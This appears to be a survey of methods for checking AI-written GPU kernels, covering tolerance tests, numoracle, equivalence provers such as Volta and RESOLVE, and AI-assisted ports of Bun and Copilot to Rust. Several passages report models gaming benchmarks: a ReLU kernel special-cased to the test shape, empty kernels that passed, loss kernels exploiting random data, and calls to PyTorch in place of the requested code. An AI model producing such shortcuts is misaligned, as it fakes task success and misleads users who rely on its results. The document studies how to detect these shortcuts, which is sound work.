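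A *barrier* is a point that every thread in the block must reach before any of them can continue. Without it, thread 0 might read part[255] before thread 255 has written it. This would be a *data race*, which happens when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. The result then depends on timing, so a kernel with a race can pass many tests and still fail later.

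PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, normally runs a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads its input from the processor's main memory and writes its result back. A custom kernel can do several operations in one pass and avoid most of these reads and writes. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for GELU, a function used in many networks, that replaces seven PyTorch kernels and runs 8.5 times as fast.

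Compilers or expert engineers usually do this work, and it can take them a long time to get the most out of new hardware. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites a GPT-3 training benchmark on which NVIDIA improved performance by 27% in a year, on the same 512 processors, through software alone. Gains of this size make AI-written kernels attractive.

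*KernelBench* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark for this task. Its 250 problems consist of 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Each problem supplies PyTorch code as the reference program, and a model tries to write a faster candidate. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed shape and accepts the candidate if the outputs match within a tolerance.

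In early 2025, fewer than 15% of the generated kernels were faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues tested seven newer models in May 2026, with five attempts per problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a kernel that passed their stricter tests for 98% of the problems, and a passing kernel that was also faster than PyTorch for 53%.

### The tolerance test and three ways it fails

The test compares each element o of the kernel's output with the same element r of the reference's output, and requires

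|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|.

The absolute tolerance is atol, and the relative tolerance is rtol. KernelBench sets both to 0.01 for 16-bit formats. If the result r is 2, the difference may be up to 0.03. If r is 0.001, the difference may be up to about 0.01, which is ten times r.

A kernel can pass without computing anything if the correct results are small enough. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a softmax problem with so many outputs that none exceeds 0.0000041, so an output of all zeros passes even at KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance of 0.0001. Two of the study's generated kernels passed with this kind of output.

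Shi describes three more general problems. The first is that a loose test can miss bugs. In vLLM, a program for running language models, one kernel read from the wrong memory location when a sequence started partway through a block of data. Its test mostly used atol = rtol = 0.5. The fix reduced these to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second bug in the same code remained until a later release. The tolerance was probably not the only cause, because the test also compared only a small part of the output. When Shi reran the faulty kernel, checks at the old tolerance caught the first bug in 75 of 80 runs.

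The second problem is that the reference may be less accurate than the kernel. For one element of a gradient computed in the 16-bit format bf16, the correct value is about 0.00146491. A kernel from the Liger library returned 0.00146484, but PyTorch's bf16 code returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. With PyTorch's result as the reference, the accurate kernel fails the check at PyTorch's default tolerances.

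The third is that legitimate error depends on the input. The kernel in that example belongs to RMSNorm, which divides each row of numbers by a measure of the row's size. When a row is close to zero, the division magnifies earlier rounding errors. In Shi's simulations, correct versions of this kernel needed atol = rtol = 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows near zero, a 20-fold difference. A tolerance of 0.125 would hide most errors on ordinary inputs, while 0.00625 would reject correct kernels on rows near zero.

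KernelBench has the same difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the 32-bit tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop mainly to kernels that add many numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which is legitimate.

Developers tend to respond to failing tests by loosening them. Shi searched the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances, and found 125 that appeared to loosen a tolerance and 70 that appeared to tighten one. After checking samples by hand and correcting for false matches, Shi estimates that loosening was about 2.5 times as common as tightening. Some of the loosening was surely right, since a tolerance can start out too strict. But some tolerances are hard to defend in a test of accuracy, such as the atol of 10,000 in one of Liger's bf16 tests.

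### A separate bound for each output

Shi's tool, *numoracle*, replaces the fixed tolerance with a bound computed for each output element on each input. The user writes a reference program and a *precision plan*, which lists where a kernel may round and to which format. The plan lets a kernel add numbers in any order, but if the kernel rounds somewhere the plan doesn't allow, it falls outside the specification.

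The tool runs the reference in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input as the kernel. For each intermediate value, it keeps a bound on the error that the permitted roundings could have caused, using rules similar to those for bounding rounding error by hand. When a row is near zero, the division in RMSNorm makes the bound larger, so the tool allows more error in that row without allowing more elsewhere.

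To keep the bounds tight, numoracle treats most rounding errors as random with mean zero, so that the total of n errors grows like √n instead of n. It also has to track when the same error is repeated. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3/512 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result and adds up the products. The rounding error of 1/512 enters the sum 4,096 times, for a total error of exactly 8. Treating the copies as independent would give a bound of 1.42 and reject a correct kernel every time. numoracle accounts for the shared rounding and gives a bound of 17.1.

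A second check tests the final rounding. Suppose the exact result is 1.998, and the kernel's value before storing it can be off by at most 0.0001. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.9921875 and 2, so a correct kernel must return 2. A faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding would return 1.9921875, which is 0.0058 from the exact result and within the 0.0079 that the ordinary error bound allows. The second check rounds both ends of the possible range, 1.9979 and 1.9981, gets 2 each time, and rejects any other output.

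### What numoracle caught

Shi tested 13 operations from the libraries Liger, Unsloth and vLLM on two generations of NVIDIA processors. On each generation, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels, most of them rewritten versions with, for example, a different block size or order of summation. Shi also planted 124 faults that changed the output, such as an extra rounding or an off-by-one error at the end of a row. The table compares numoracle with three fixed checks on the main test inputs. A fault counts as caught only if the check also accepts the correct kernel on the same input.

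| Check | False alarms in 3,600 correct runs | Faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0 | 116 |
| Formula proposed for AMD's kernel library | 646 | 83 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 208 | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 1,210 | 59 |

The libraries' own tolerances cover only some number formats. On the inputs they cover, they caught 77 faults and numoracle caught 106.

A fixed tolerance can do much better when chosen with hindsight. On the Liger inputs used to choose them, the best tolerances for each operation and format caught 52 of 53 faults with no false alarms, compared with numoracle's 50. But these tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs on rows near zero. Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning tolerances in advance. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of Liger inputs, none caught more than 31 of the 53 faults.

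Of the eight faults that numoracle missed, some had effects too small to distinguish from permitted rounding on the main inputs, and one made the result more accurate.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes, among other things, that rounding errors have mean zero. This assumption fails on inputs such as lists of identical numbers, but it mattered little here. When numoracle used worst-case bounds instead, it caught the same 116 faults, although on somewhat fewer runs. The worst-case bounds were two to four times wider for some more complicated operations, such as matrix multiplication in 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

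The tool also assumes that the processor's built-in functions and matrix units are as accurate as the tool's model of them. A short calibration on each processor tests this but can't prove it. If the numbers might overflow, the tool doesn't certify the result, which happened in 634 of 17,016 runs on deliberately unusual inputs.

The precision plan is a bigger problem for AI-written code. All the kernels in these experiments came from established libraries, and Shi could work out their intended roundings. For a new kernel from a language model, someone has to decide which roundings are acceptable. Copying them from the kernel being checked would make the plan permit any loss of precision the model had introduced.

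### Faults that the test inputs don't reveal

Even a perfect bound can't expose a faulty kernel if its output is right on every test input. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of a bug that appears only for some input shapes. A softmax kernel divides e^x for each number x in a row by the sum of those powers. It usually processes a block of fixed size, so it should fill any spare positions with −∞, which adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum. One faulty kernel uses 0 instead, which adds e⁰ = 1 for every spare position. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each element instead of 1/3. The error disappears when the row fills the block. This kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen shapes but on none of ten regular ones.

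Sarkar's checker varies the shape and number format and compares the output with a 64-bit reference. In the main test, it caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. But Sarkar planted the faults by hand, so the results don't measure how often models make such mistakes. Six of the faults produce wrong output on nearly every shape, and one doubles every output, which a sensible tolerance should catch on ordinary inputs. The faults that depend on shape are better evidence against the standard test.

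Some generated kernels seem tailored to the test. One KernelBench problem requires computing ReLU, but its random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has the benchmark's exact shape, 4,096 by 393,216, and computes ReLU properly otherwise. The measured speed-up was 374×. Varying the shape, as Sarkar does, would not expose this shortcut.

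Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the shape fixed and varied the values. They multiplied the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a new one.

Some of these were numerically unstable methods rather than shortcuts. Several models computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which needs only one pass over the data but can lose most of its accuracy to cancellation. In one such kernel, the error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

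A few shortcuts passed even the new tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that passed and were faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review judged four to be real exploits. One of the four computes an average loss over a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. The reference multiplies each column by its own label, 1 or −1, but the kernel applies the labels to the rows. With independent random data, the two averages over a billion entries are almost equal. On a table with two rows of (1, 0) and labels (1, −1), the reference returns 0.5 and the kernel returns 1.

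Another of the four is debatable. It multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and stops once the running product has underflowed to 0, leaving the remaining outputs at 0. This is much faster on the benchmark's inputs, where the product reaches 0 within about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The results differ from those of the full multiplication only if a later number is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations like 0/0).

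Some of the most suspicious speed-ups came from correct kernels. On three problems, the reference always returns zeros. GPT-5.5 therefore wrote kernels that return zeros directly, up to 235 times as fast as PyTorch. An equivalence checker should accept these kernels, because the mistake is in the benchmark. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found that models also often passed by calling PyTorch or a vendor's library instead of writing a kernel in the requested language. One model had 23 correct operations, but its own code did most of the computation in only ten.

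Benchmark designers can measure how good their tests are by planting faults, as Shi did. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) provides 124 rules for planting them in GPU kernels. But as *LARK* (2026) points out, even with stricter tests, a kernel's correctness on untested inputs is still an assumption.

### Checks that need no tolerance

A strict checker may reject many kernels merely because its tolerances are tight, so *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) separates out the failures that don't depend on any tolerance. Shah and Shrestha audited a public collection of model-written kernels from Dr. Kernel, a project that trains models to write such code. They selected seven types of operation and removed kernels that their own software couldn't compile, which left 2,638. The collection has no column for correctness, so they counted a kernel as accepted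 if it had a recorded speed-up.

Of these kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed in at least one of five ways:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity | 868 |
| Gave different outputs on repeated runs | 126 |
| Did not run | 62 |
| Reused the memory of an earlier output | 25 |
| Caused a GPU error during the checks | 16 |

Reusing memory can make a kernel look fast. One matrix multiplication kernel had a recorded speed-up of about 4×, but it returned its result in the same memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result.

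Most of the headline failure rate comes from the check in the first row, and without that check the rate is 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha put NaNs and infinities into the input. They argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should treat these values as PyTorch does, because NaNs often warn engineers that a training run has gone wrong. But a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs, and Zhang and colleagues regard such differences as arguable. If the precondition allows only finite inputs, failing this check doesn't show that a kernel is wrong.

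Shah and Shrestha also ran checks that use tolerances, for example on very large inputs and in 16-bit formats. In total, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check, or 42.9% if the check on NaNs and infinities is excluded. KernelBench's original test, with atol = rtol = 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that failed Shah and Shrestha's checks and rejected only 14 that passed them.

Not all of those 1,487 are clearly broken. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be broken outright, eight to depend on the tolerance, and seven to be out of scope. They chose the sample to cover every kind of failure, so the proportions may not hold for the whole set.

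They also audited 213 kernels from an archive published by Sakana AI, all marked as correct there. Excluding numerical precision failures, 43 (20%) failed a check, 37 of them because they did not work on a new input shape. Only one returned wrong values in the check on varied inputs.

Zhang and colleagues would not count a fixed shape as a fault. Programmers routinely write a kernel for one shape, because the compiler can produce faster code when the size of every loop is fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a kernel that works only for up to 64 channels and runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. KernelBench doesn't settle whether a fixed shape is a fault, because its PyTorch code accepts many shapes but its tests use only one.

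## Proving AI-written GPU kernels equivalent

A proof can cover inputs that tests miss, but it needs a definition of equality. Recent systems define equality in three ways: two kernels compute the same function of exact real numbers, both satisfy the same specification about real numbers, or both return the same 32-bit numbers.

### Running kernels on symbols

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta reads two kernels in PTX, the assembly-like code that NVIDIA's compilers produce, and runs them on symbols instead of numbers. For example, if a thread adds two inputs a and b, the result is the formula a + b. When the run ends, every output element is a formula in the inputs, and Volta tries to prove that the two kernels' formulas are equal for all real numbers.

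A GPU can run the threads of a kernel in an enormous number of orders, but Volta tries only one. It runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then moves on to the next. For each memory location, it records which threads have read or written it since they last synchronized. If the earlier kernel for adding 512 numbers had no barrier, Volta would find thread 0 reading part[1] and thread 1 writing to it, and would report a data race. If every thread is waiting at a barrier that can never open, Volta reports a deadlock.

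One order is enough because of a property called *confluence*. If there is no race, two neighbouring steps from different threads either use different memory locations or only read the same one, so swapping them doesn't change the result. Repeated swaps can turn any order into any other. Therefore, either all orders lead to the same formulas or all lead to an error. Driscoll and colleagues checked the proof of confluence in the proof assistant Agda.

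The argument requires that input values never affect which memory locations a thread uses or which barriers it reaches. Otherwise a race might occur only on some inputs, and a single symbolic run could not rule it out.

### Two ways to compute softmax

The ordinary way to compute softmax for two inputs x₁ and x₂ gives, for the first output,

y₁ = e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step of language models, uses an *online* version. It reads the inputs one at a time and keeps the largest value so far, m, and a running denominator, d:

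```
m := -∞
d := 0
for each input v:
    new := max(m, v)
    d := d * e^(m - new) + e^(v - new)
    m := new
```

The first output is then e^(x₁ − m) / d. After the first input, m is x₁ and d is 1. After the second, m is the larger of the two inputs, which we can call M, and d is e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M). So the online version returns

y₁′ = e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M)).

To compare the fractions, we can multiply each numerator by the other denominator and subtract:

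e^(x₁)·(e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M)) − e^(x₁ − M)·(e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

Expanding this gives e^(2x₁ − M) + e^(x₁ + x₂ − M), minus the same two terms, which is 0, so the outputs are equal. This holds for any M, so it doesn't matter which input is larger.

Volta's general procedure also expands the difference and collects terms with the same exponent. The result has the form

p₁·e^(h₁) + p₂·e^(h₂) + … + pₙ·e^(hₙ),

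where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs and no two exponents differ by only a constant. Driscoll and colleagues proved that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Roughly, if the inputs grow in a suitable direction, one exponential eventually outgrows all the others, and no polynomial can make up for the gap. Nothing can cancel that term, so its p must be zero, and the same argument applies to the terms that remain.

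The procedure therefore always gives the right answer for formulas of this kind. The guarantee doesn't cover maximums or nested exponentials, which Volta simplifies with rules that work for common kernels.

A general solver does much worse on exponentials. Driscoll and colleagues gave Z3 the formulas for a single output element of three FlashAttention kernels. It returned "unknown" each time, even when they added the rule e^x·e^y = e^(x + y) and let it run for more than five minutes.

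On real hardware, the two versions of softmax are not equal. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, e^100 is too large for a 32-bit number, so the ordinary version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The online version returns 1, which is correct to within rounding, so here the candidate is better than the reference. But Volta would also accept a change from the online version to the ordinary one, which would introduce the overflow.

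### What Volta has proved

Driscoll and colleagues tested kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. The counts include each tutorial's first version, which they compared with itself.

| Kernels | Written by | Result | Seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, 7 versions | NVIDIA tutorial | 4 proved, 3 with races | Under 0.01 |
| Matrix multiplication, 7 versions | Online tutorial | 7 proved | 121–135 |
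| FlashAttention, 3 versions | People | 3 proved | 158–163 |
| Convolution | Language model | 1 proved | 46 |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 versions | Claude Code | 3 proved | 42–53 |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 sizes | TileLang compiler | 3 proved | 4–79 |

The three kernels with races assumed that threads in a group of 32 stay in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. The AI-written convolution had gone through 13 rounds of optimization and ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch.

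These results show that Volta can handle heavily optimized code. They are weaker evidence about how well it catches language models' mistakes, because Volta proved all four AI-written kernels correct. Every rejection in the table was due to a race rather than a wrong formula.

Volta only works on kernels with fixed array sizes and a fixed number of threads, where every branch and memory address can be worked out without knowing the input values. These restrictions allow most matrix operations but exclude sorting and picking the k largest numbers. Volta also can't handle the asynchronous memory copies that many of the newest kernels use.

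It compares the kernels one block of threads at a time, and the experiments checked only the first block, on the assumption that all blocks behave alike. The convolution's output has 302,500 columns, and each block computes up to 128 of them, which leaves 36 for the last block. The check would miss a bug that affects only those 36 columns.

Several other systems prove equality over the real numbers. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool from Gimlet Labs that translates PyTorch programs and kernels in the Triton language into formulas for Z3. The tool works on code without loops. On KernelBench's single operations, it proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant cut to 32-bit precision, which caused an error about a hundred times smaller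 than a typical tolerance. Over the real numbers, any change to a constant makes two programs different, but many users would accept an error this small.

*ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to write annotations for safety proofs and, separately, to write equivalence proofs in Rocq. On the same set of problems, it verified memory and thread safety for up to 74% of kernels but equivalence for only 14%. Browne and colleagues point out that a language model also translates each kernel into Rocq, so a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program.

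Two newer tools are designed to check more realistic code. Volta needs a reference written as a GPU kernel, while *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) compares existing CUDA code (NVIDIA's dialect of C++) directly with PyTorch. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) applies symbolic execution to production kernels and reduces the array sizes to limit the computation.

### Both kernels meet one specification

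*RESOLVE* describes a system that takes a less direct route. Its proofs use Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs that Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues (2026), in *Kuiper*, built inside the proof assistant F*. Kuiper has a relation f ≈ r, which one can read as "the floating-point number f approximates the real number r". Proofs can use rules such as this one:

if f ≈ r and g ≈ s, then f + g ≈ r + s.

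The first addition rounds and the second is exact. With this rule, one can prove that (f + g) + h and f + (g + h) approximate the same real sum, but not that they are the same floating-point number, which is false in general. Two kernels that add in different orders can therefore satisfy the same specification.

The relation puts no limit on the error. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, and by Kuiper's rules this result approximates 1.

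Kuiper cannot yet express many features of fast kernels, so RESOLVE uses tests to connect the original kernels to the proof. RESOLVE works in three stages.

The first stage looks for results that depend on timing. RESOLVE records the kernel's memory accesses and finds places where two threads might conflict. It then reruns the kernel with random delays of up to 5,000 processor cycles in those places and compares the contents of memory, bit for bit, with those from an undisturbed run. Any difference means the result depends on the order in which threads run.

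In the second stage, an AI agent rewrites both kernels with as little parallelism as possible, usually as single-threaded code. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the output of the kernel it came from bit for bit on every test input. This comparison needs no tolerance because the rewrite is supposed to keep every rounding step.

In the third stage, agents translate the simplified programs into Kuiper, again checking that the outputs match exactly. An agent writes a specification from the reference alone, so the candidate can't influence it. Agents then prove that both Kuiper programs satisfy this specification. To show that the kernels are equivalent, the specification must determine the exact real result for each input. Two kernels that compute different things could both satisfy a specification that required only memory safety.

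So the proof covers the Kuiper programs, not the original kernels. Suppose a kernel has a special case for a rare input, and the agent leaves that case out of the simplified version. If no test uses that input, RESOLVE may accept the kernel even if the special case is wrong.

The first stage also misses some faults. In RESOLVE's evaluation, the timing tests caught 92 of 143 synchronization faults planted in kernels. Of the 51 they missed, three were in code that never ran, and 28 caused races that didn't affect the final result. The other 20 involved threads in the same group of 32, and the delays can't separate those threads. Volta, by contrast, proves that a kernel has none of the kinds of races it models, but it handles fewer kernels.

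### What RESOLVE found

For the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a candidate for each of KernelBench's 100 single operations, retrying until the candidate passed the benchmark's tolerance tests. Fifteen candidates returned the same bits as the reference on all of RESOLVE's test inputs, so they were not put through the proof step.

Two candidates, which were supposed to compute the functions ELU and hardtanh, were empty and didn't read or write any memory. Even so, both had passed the tolerance tests. RESOLVE detected them by counting memory accesses, without needing a proof.

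The developers took 14 of the remaining candidates through all three stages:

- Eleven passed, with specifications that the developers also inspected by hand.
- Two used low-level instructions that Kuiper does not support.
- One replaced the exponential in a sigmoid function with a polynomial approximation.

The approximation may well be accurate enough, but it is a different function of the real numbers, so no proof of equivalence exists. But RESOLVE can accept CUDA's faster, less accurate exponential, because Kuiper assumes that it approximates the same real function as the standard exponential. The whole process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, mostly for the specification and proof.

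RESOLVE also handled three versions of a kernel that combines several steps of a language model and runs up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. These versions use asynchronous copies and other features that Kuiper can't model directly. Two of them returned identical bits, so one proof covered both.

The most striking bugs were in *mega-kernels*, which run much of a model, or all of it, in a single launch. The timing tests exposed four previously unreported issues in three published systems:

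- In LUCE, one block could reset a barrier's counters while other blocks were still arriving.
- Also in LUCE, several blocks wrote to the same temporary memory.
- FlashMoE and FastMoE each send pieces of text to specialized parts of a model, and drop some when one part is full. Which pieces they dropped depended on which threads arrived first.

The LUCE issues are clear bugs. It is harder to judge whether the dropped text is a bug, because neither system guarantees that it will drop the same pieces every time, although the usual reference implementations do. AI agents repaired all four issues. The repair to FastMoE made it 10.5% slower, and the other repairs changed the speed by less than 2%.

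None of these discoveries came from the proof stage, so the results for these three systems are evidence only for careful testing. After the repairs, FastMoE matched its reference bit for bit and needed no proof. RESOLVE couldn't complete a proof for FlashMoE because Kuiper doesn't support one of its operations, which returns the position of the largest number. It couldn't complete one for LUCE because the simplification stage can't handle LUCE's matrix instructions.

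Writing the kernel in Kuiper from the start is one way to avoid the gap between the kernel and the proof. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) presents verified implementations of all 100 single operations, written almost entirely by AI agents. Kuiper turns its programs into CUDA code, so no agent has to translate an existing kernel. But the proofs cover only partial correctness, as Martínez and colleagues note, so they don't rule out a kernel that never finishes.

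### Equality of 32-bit numbers

In Browne and colleagues' system, an AI agent writes a CUDA kernel that must return the same 32-bit floating-point numbers as a specification derived from the PyTorch program. The system checks this in Lean. It separately uses VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, to check that every memory access is valid and that there are no races.

Ordinary programs, not language models, translate the PyTorch program and the kernel into Lean. These translators always produce the same output for the same input, and people can inspect and correct them, but they support only a limited part of CUDA. The kernel translator also assumes that there are no races, which lets it replace the parallel threads with a sequential loop. The equality proof therefore depends on the VerCors check too.

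An SMT solver first tries to prove that the translated kernel meets its specification. If the solver fails, a second agent can write a proof in Lean or supply facts that help the solver. That agent cannot add its own assumptions, because the system checks that the finished proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. If either check fails, the first agent receives the errors and tries again, up to five times.

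The floating-point standard does not define how to round exponentials, so the system treats the exponential as an unknown function E. If a sigmoid is specified as 1 / (1 + E(−x)) and the kernel computes the same expression, the results agree whatever E is. The proof assumes only that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential routine.

The system can't prove that E(x) / (1 + E(x)) gives the same result, and it shouldn't. The two expressions are equal over the real numbers, but at x = 100 this one divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the original returns 1. The system also treats CUDA's faster exponential as a separate unknown function. When GPT-5.6 Terra used the faster version in a kernel for ELU, the proof failed, and the model switched back to the standard exponential.

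Browne and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on 30 KernelBench problems that their translators support. The table gives the number of problems where each model's kernel passed the equality check, and the number where one kernel passed both checks.

| Type of problem | Problems | Opus 5: equality | Opus 5: both | Terra: equality | Terra: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output from one input | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
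| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Matrix multiplication plus other steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 22 | 18 | 11 |

Each model passed the safety check on 23 problems. Kernels often failed the check because annotations were missing, not because the kernels were unsafe. For example, Opus 5 passed on its second attempt at one matrix multiplication by stating the sizes of the arrays, without changing the code that did the calculation. Browne and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem, so the comparison between the models is rough.

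### Negative zero and NaN

Floating-point numbers include both 0 and −0, which compare as equal but have different bits. On one problem ending in a ReLU, Opus 5 wrote a kernel that replaced every y < 0 with 0 and left other values unchanged. Since −0 < 0 is false, the kernel returned −0 for an input of −0, while the reference returned 0. The system rejected the kernel because of this one value. The kernel would have passed a proof over the real numbers, which have only one zero. The difference is harmless in most programs, but it can matter if later code divides by the result, because 1/0 is infinity and 1/(−0) is minus infinity.

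A later attempt replaced every y ≤ 0 with 0. This version agreed with the reference on all inputs, but the system rejected it because the solver couldn't complete the proof. The next version, which handled NaN explicitly, passed.

The NaN case involved softmax. To find the largest number in a row, Terra used a CUDA function that ignores NaN when comparing it with an ordinary number, whereas the reference's maximum returns NaN if either number is NaN. All five of Terra's attempts failed the equality check for this reason. Opus 5 passed because its maximum treated NaN the same way as the reference's.

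Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy. The two maximums do differ, but the difference behind the rejection may affect only an intermediate value and leave the kernel's final output unchanged. In an ordinary softmax, a NaN in the row also enters the sum in the denominator, so every output in that row is NaN whichever maximum the kernel uses.

### Which changes each system accepts

Suppose a candidate differs from the reference in just one of the following ways, and the system can otherwise handle both programs. The definitions of equality then lead to these results:

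| Change in the candidate | Volta | RESOLVE | Lean and VerCors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds numbers in another order | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Returns −0 instead of 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Overflows where the reference does not | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Keeps a running total in fp16 instead of 32 bits | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Replaces e^x with a polynomial approximation | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

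A real-number proof can miss a large error in the fp16 running total. Just above 2,048, the numbers that fp16 can store are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones this way returns 2,048, half the correct answer. Volta treats conversion between number formats as having no effect, so it would accept this kernel, although a single test on suitable input would expose the error. Real-number proofs and numerical tests therefore work well together, since the proofs catch mistakes in the formula, even those with tiny or rare effects, and the tests catch large losses of accuracy. *LARK* does both, proving equivalence with exact arithmetic in Lean and testing the floating-point behaviour.

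Exact floating-point equality has the opposite weakness. In a matrix multiplication, the specification fixes the order of the additions, so Browne and colleagues' system would reject a kernel that splits each sum among several threads, even if the new order is more accurate. It would also reject the change from ordinary to online softmax. Browne and colleagues say they are not trying to produce fast kernels.

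Some optimization is still possible when the results must be bit-identical. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes checkers that decide whether two compiled kernels always return the same bits. An automatic tuner can then search for the fastest kernel among those with identical results.

### The missing proof of a tolerance

None of the three systems proves that two kernels' outputs differ by at most a stated ε, and no published system appears to prove this for whole GPU kernels on all permitted inputs. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and leaves numerical accuracy to future work. *KernelArmor* (2026) proves only memory and thread safety. Shi's numoracle tool comes closest, but each of its error bounds applies only to the input of one run.

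Many of the necessary parts exist. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a Lean library that proves error bounds for sums and for the dot products in a matrix multiplication, in some cases for every input in a given range. One could combine such a bound with a proof that two kernels are equal over the real numbers. For example, suppose two kernels each add up 4,096 products for every output, entirely in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and without overflow or underflow. Each product goes through at most 4,096 roundings. By the triangle inequality, the outputs differ by at most about 0.0005 times the sum of the products' absolute values.

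To turn this calculation into a proof, a tool would have to establish which roundings each kernel performs, and Volta discards that information. Driscoll and colleagues also doubt that the resulting bound would be useful, because worst-case bounds for reordered sums are huge on contrived inputs. Their objection is fair for 16-bit arithmetic, or when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. But if all the matrix entries are non-negative, the bound in this example is about 0.05% of the exact result, much tighter than the 1% relative tolerance KernelBench uses for 16-bit formats.

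## AI rewrites of ordinary code, and proofs written by the models

GPU kernels are short and mostly do arithmetic. AI systems now also rewrite ordinary software with hundreds of thousands of lines, most of which handle files, text, memory and network connections. The rewritten program's outputs usually have to match the original's exactly, so a proof has to show equivalence rather than closeness within a tolerance. But these programs are far larger than any that the tools described so far have handled.

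### Three large ports

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun had 535,496 lines in the language Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026 Sumner had a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. (He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

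Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that changed as little behaviour as possible. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they run on either version. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he didn't skip or delete any.

Copies of the model also reviewed each other's work. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. One of the bugs they found was in code that had compiled without errors. The code passed a block of memory to a library that closes pipes in the background, then freed the block before the library had finished with it.

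After the merge, Bun's developers began continuously *fuzzing* its parsers, which means running them on generated inputs. The 100 billion runs so far have led to about 15 proposed fixes.

GitHub ported the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives the size of the result as 800,000 lines. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and that GitHub checked it with automated tests and human review. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the port to one engineer and put the model fees at $120,000.

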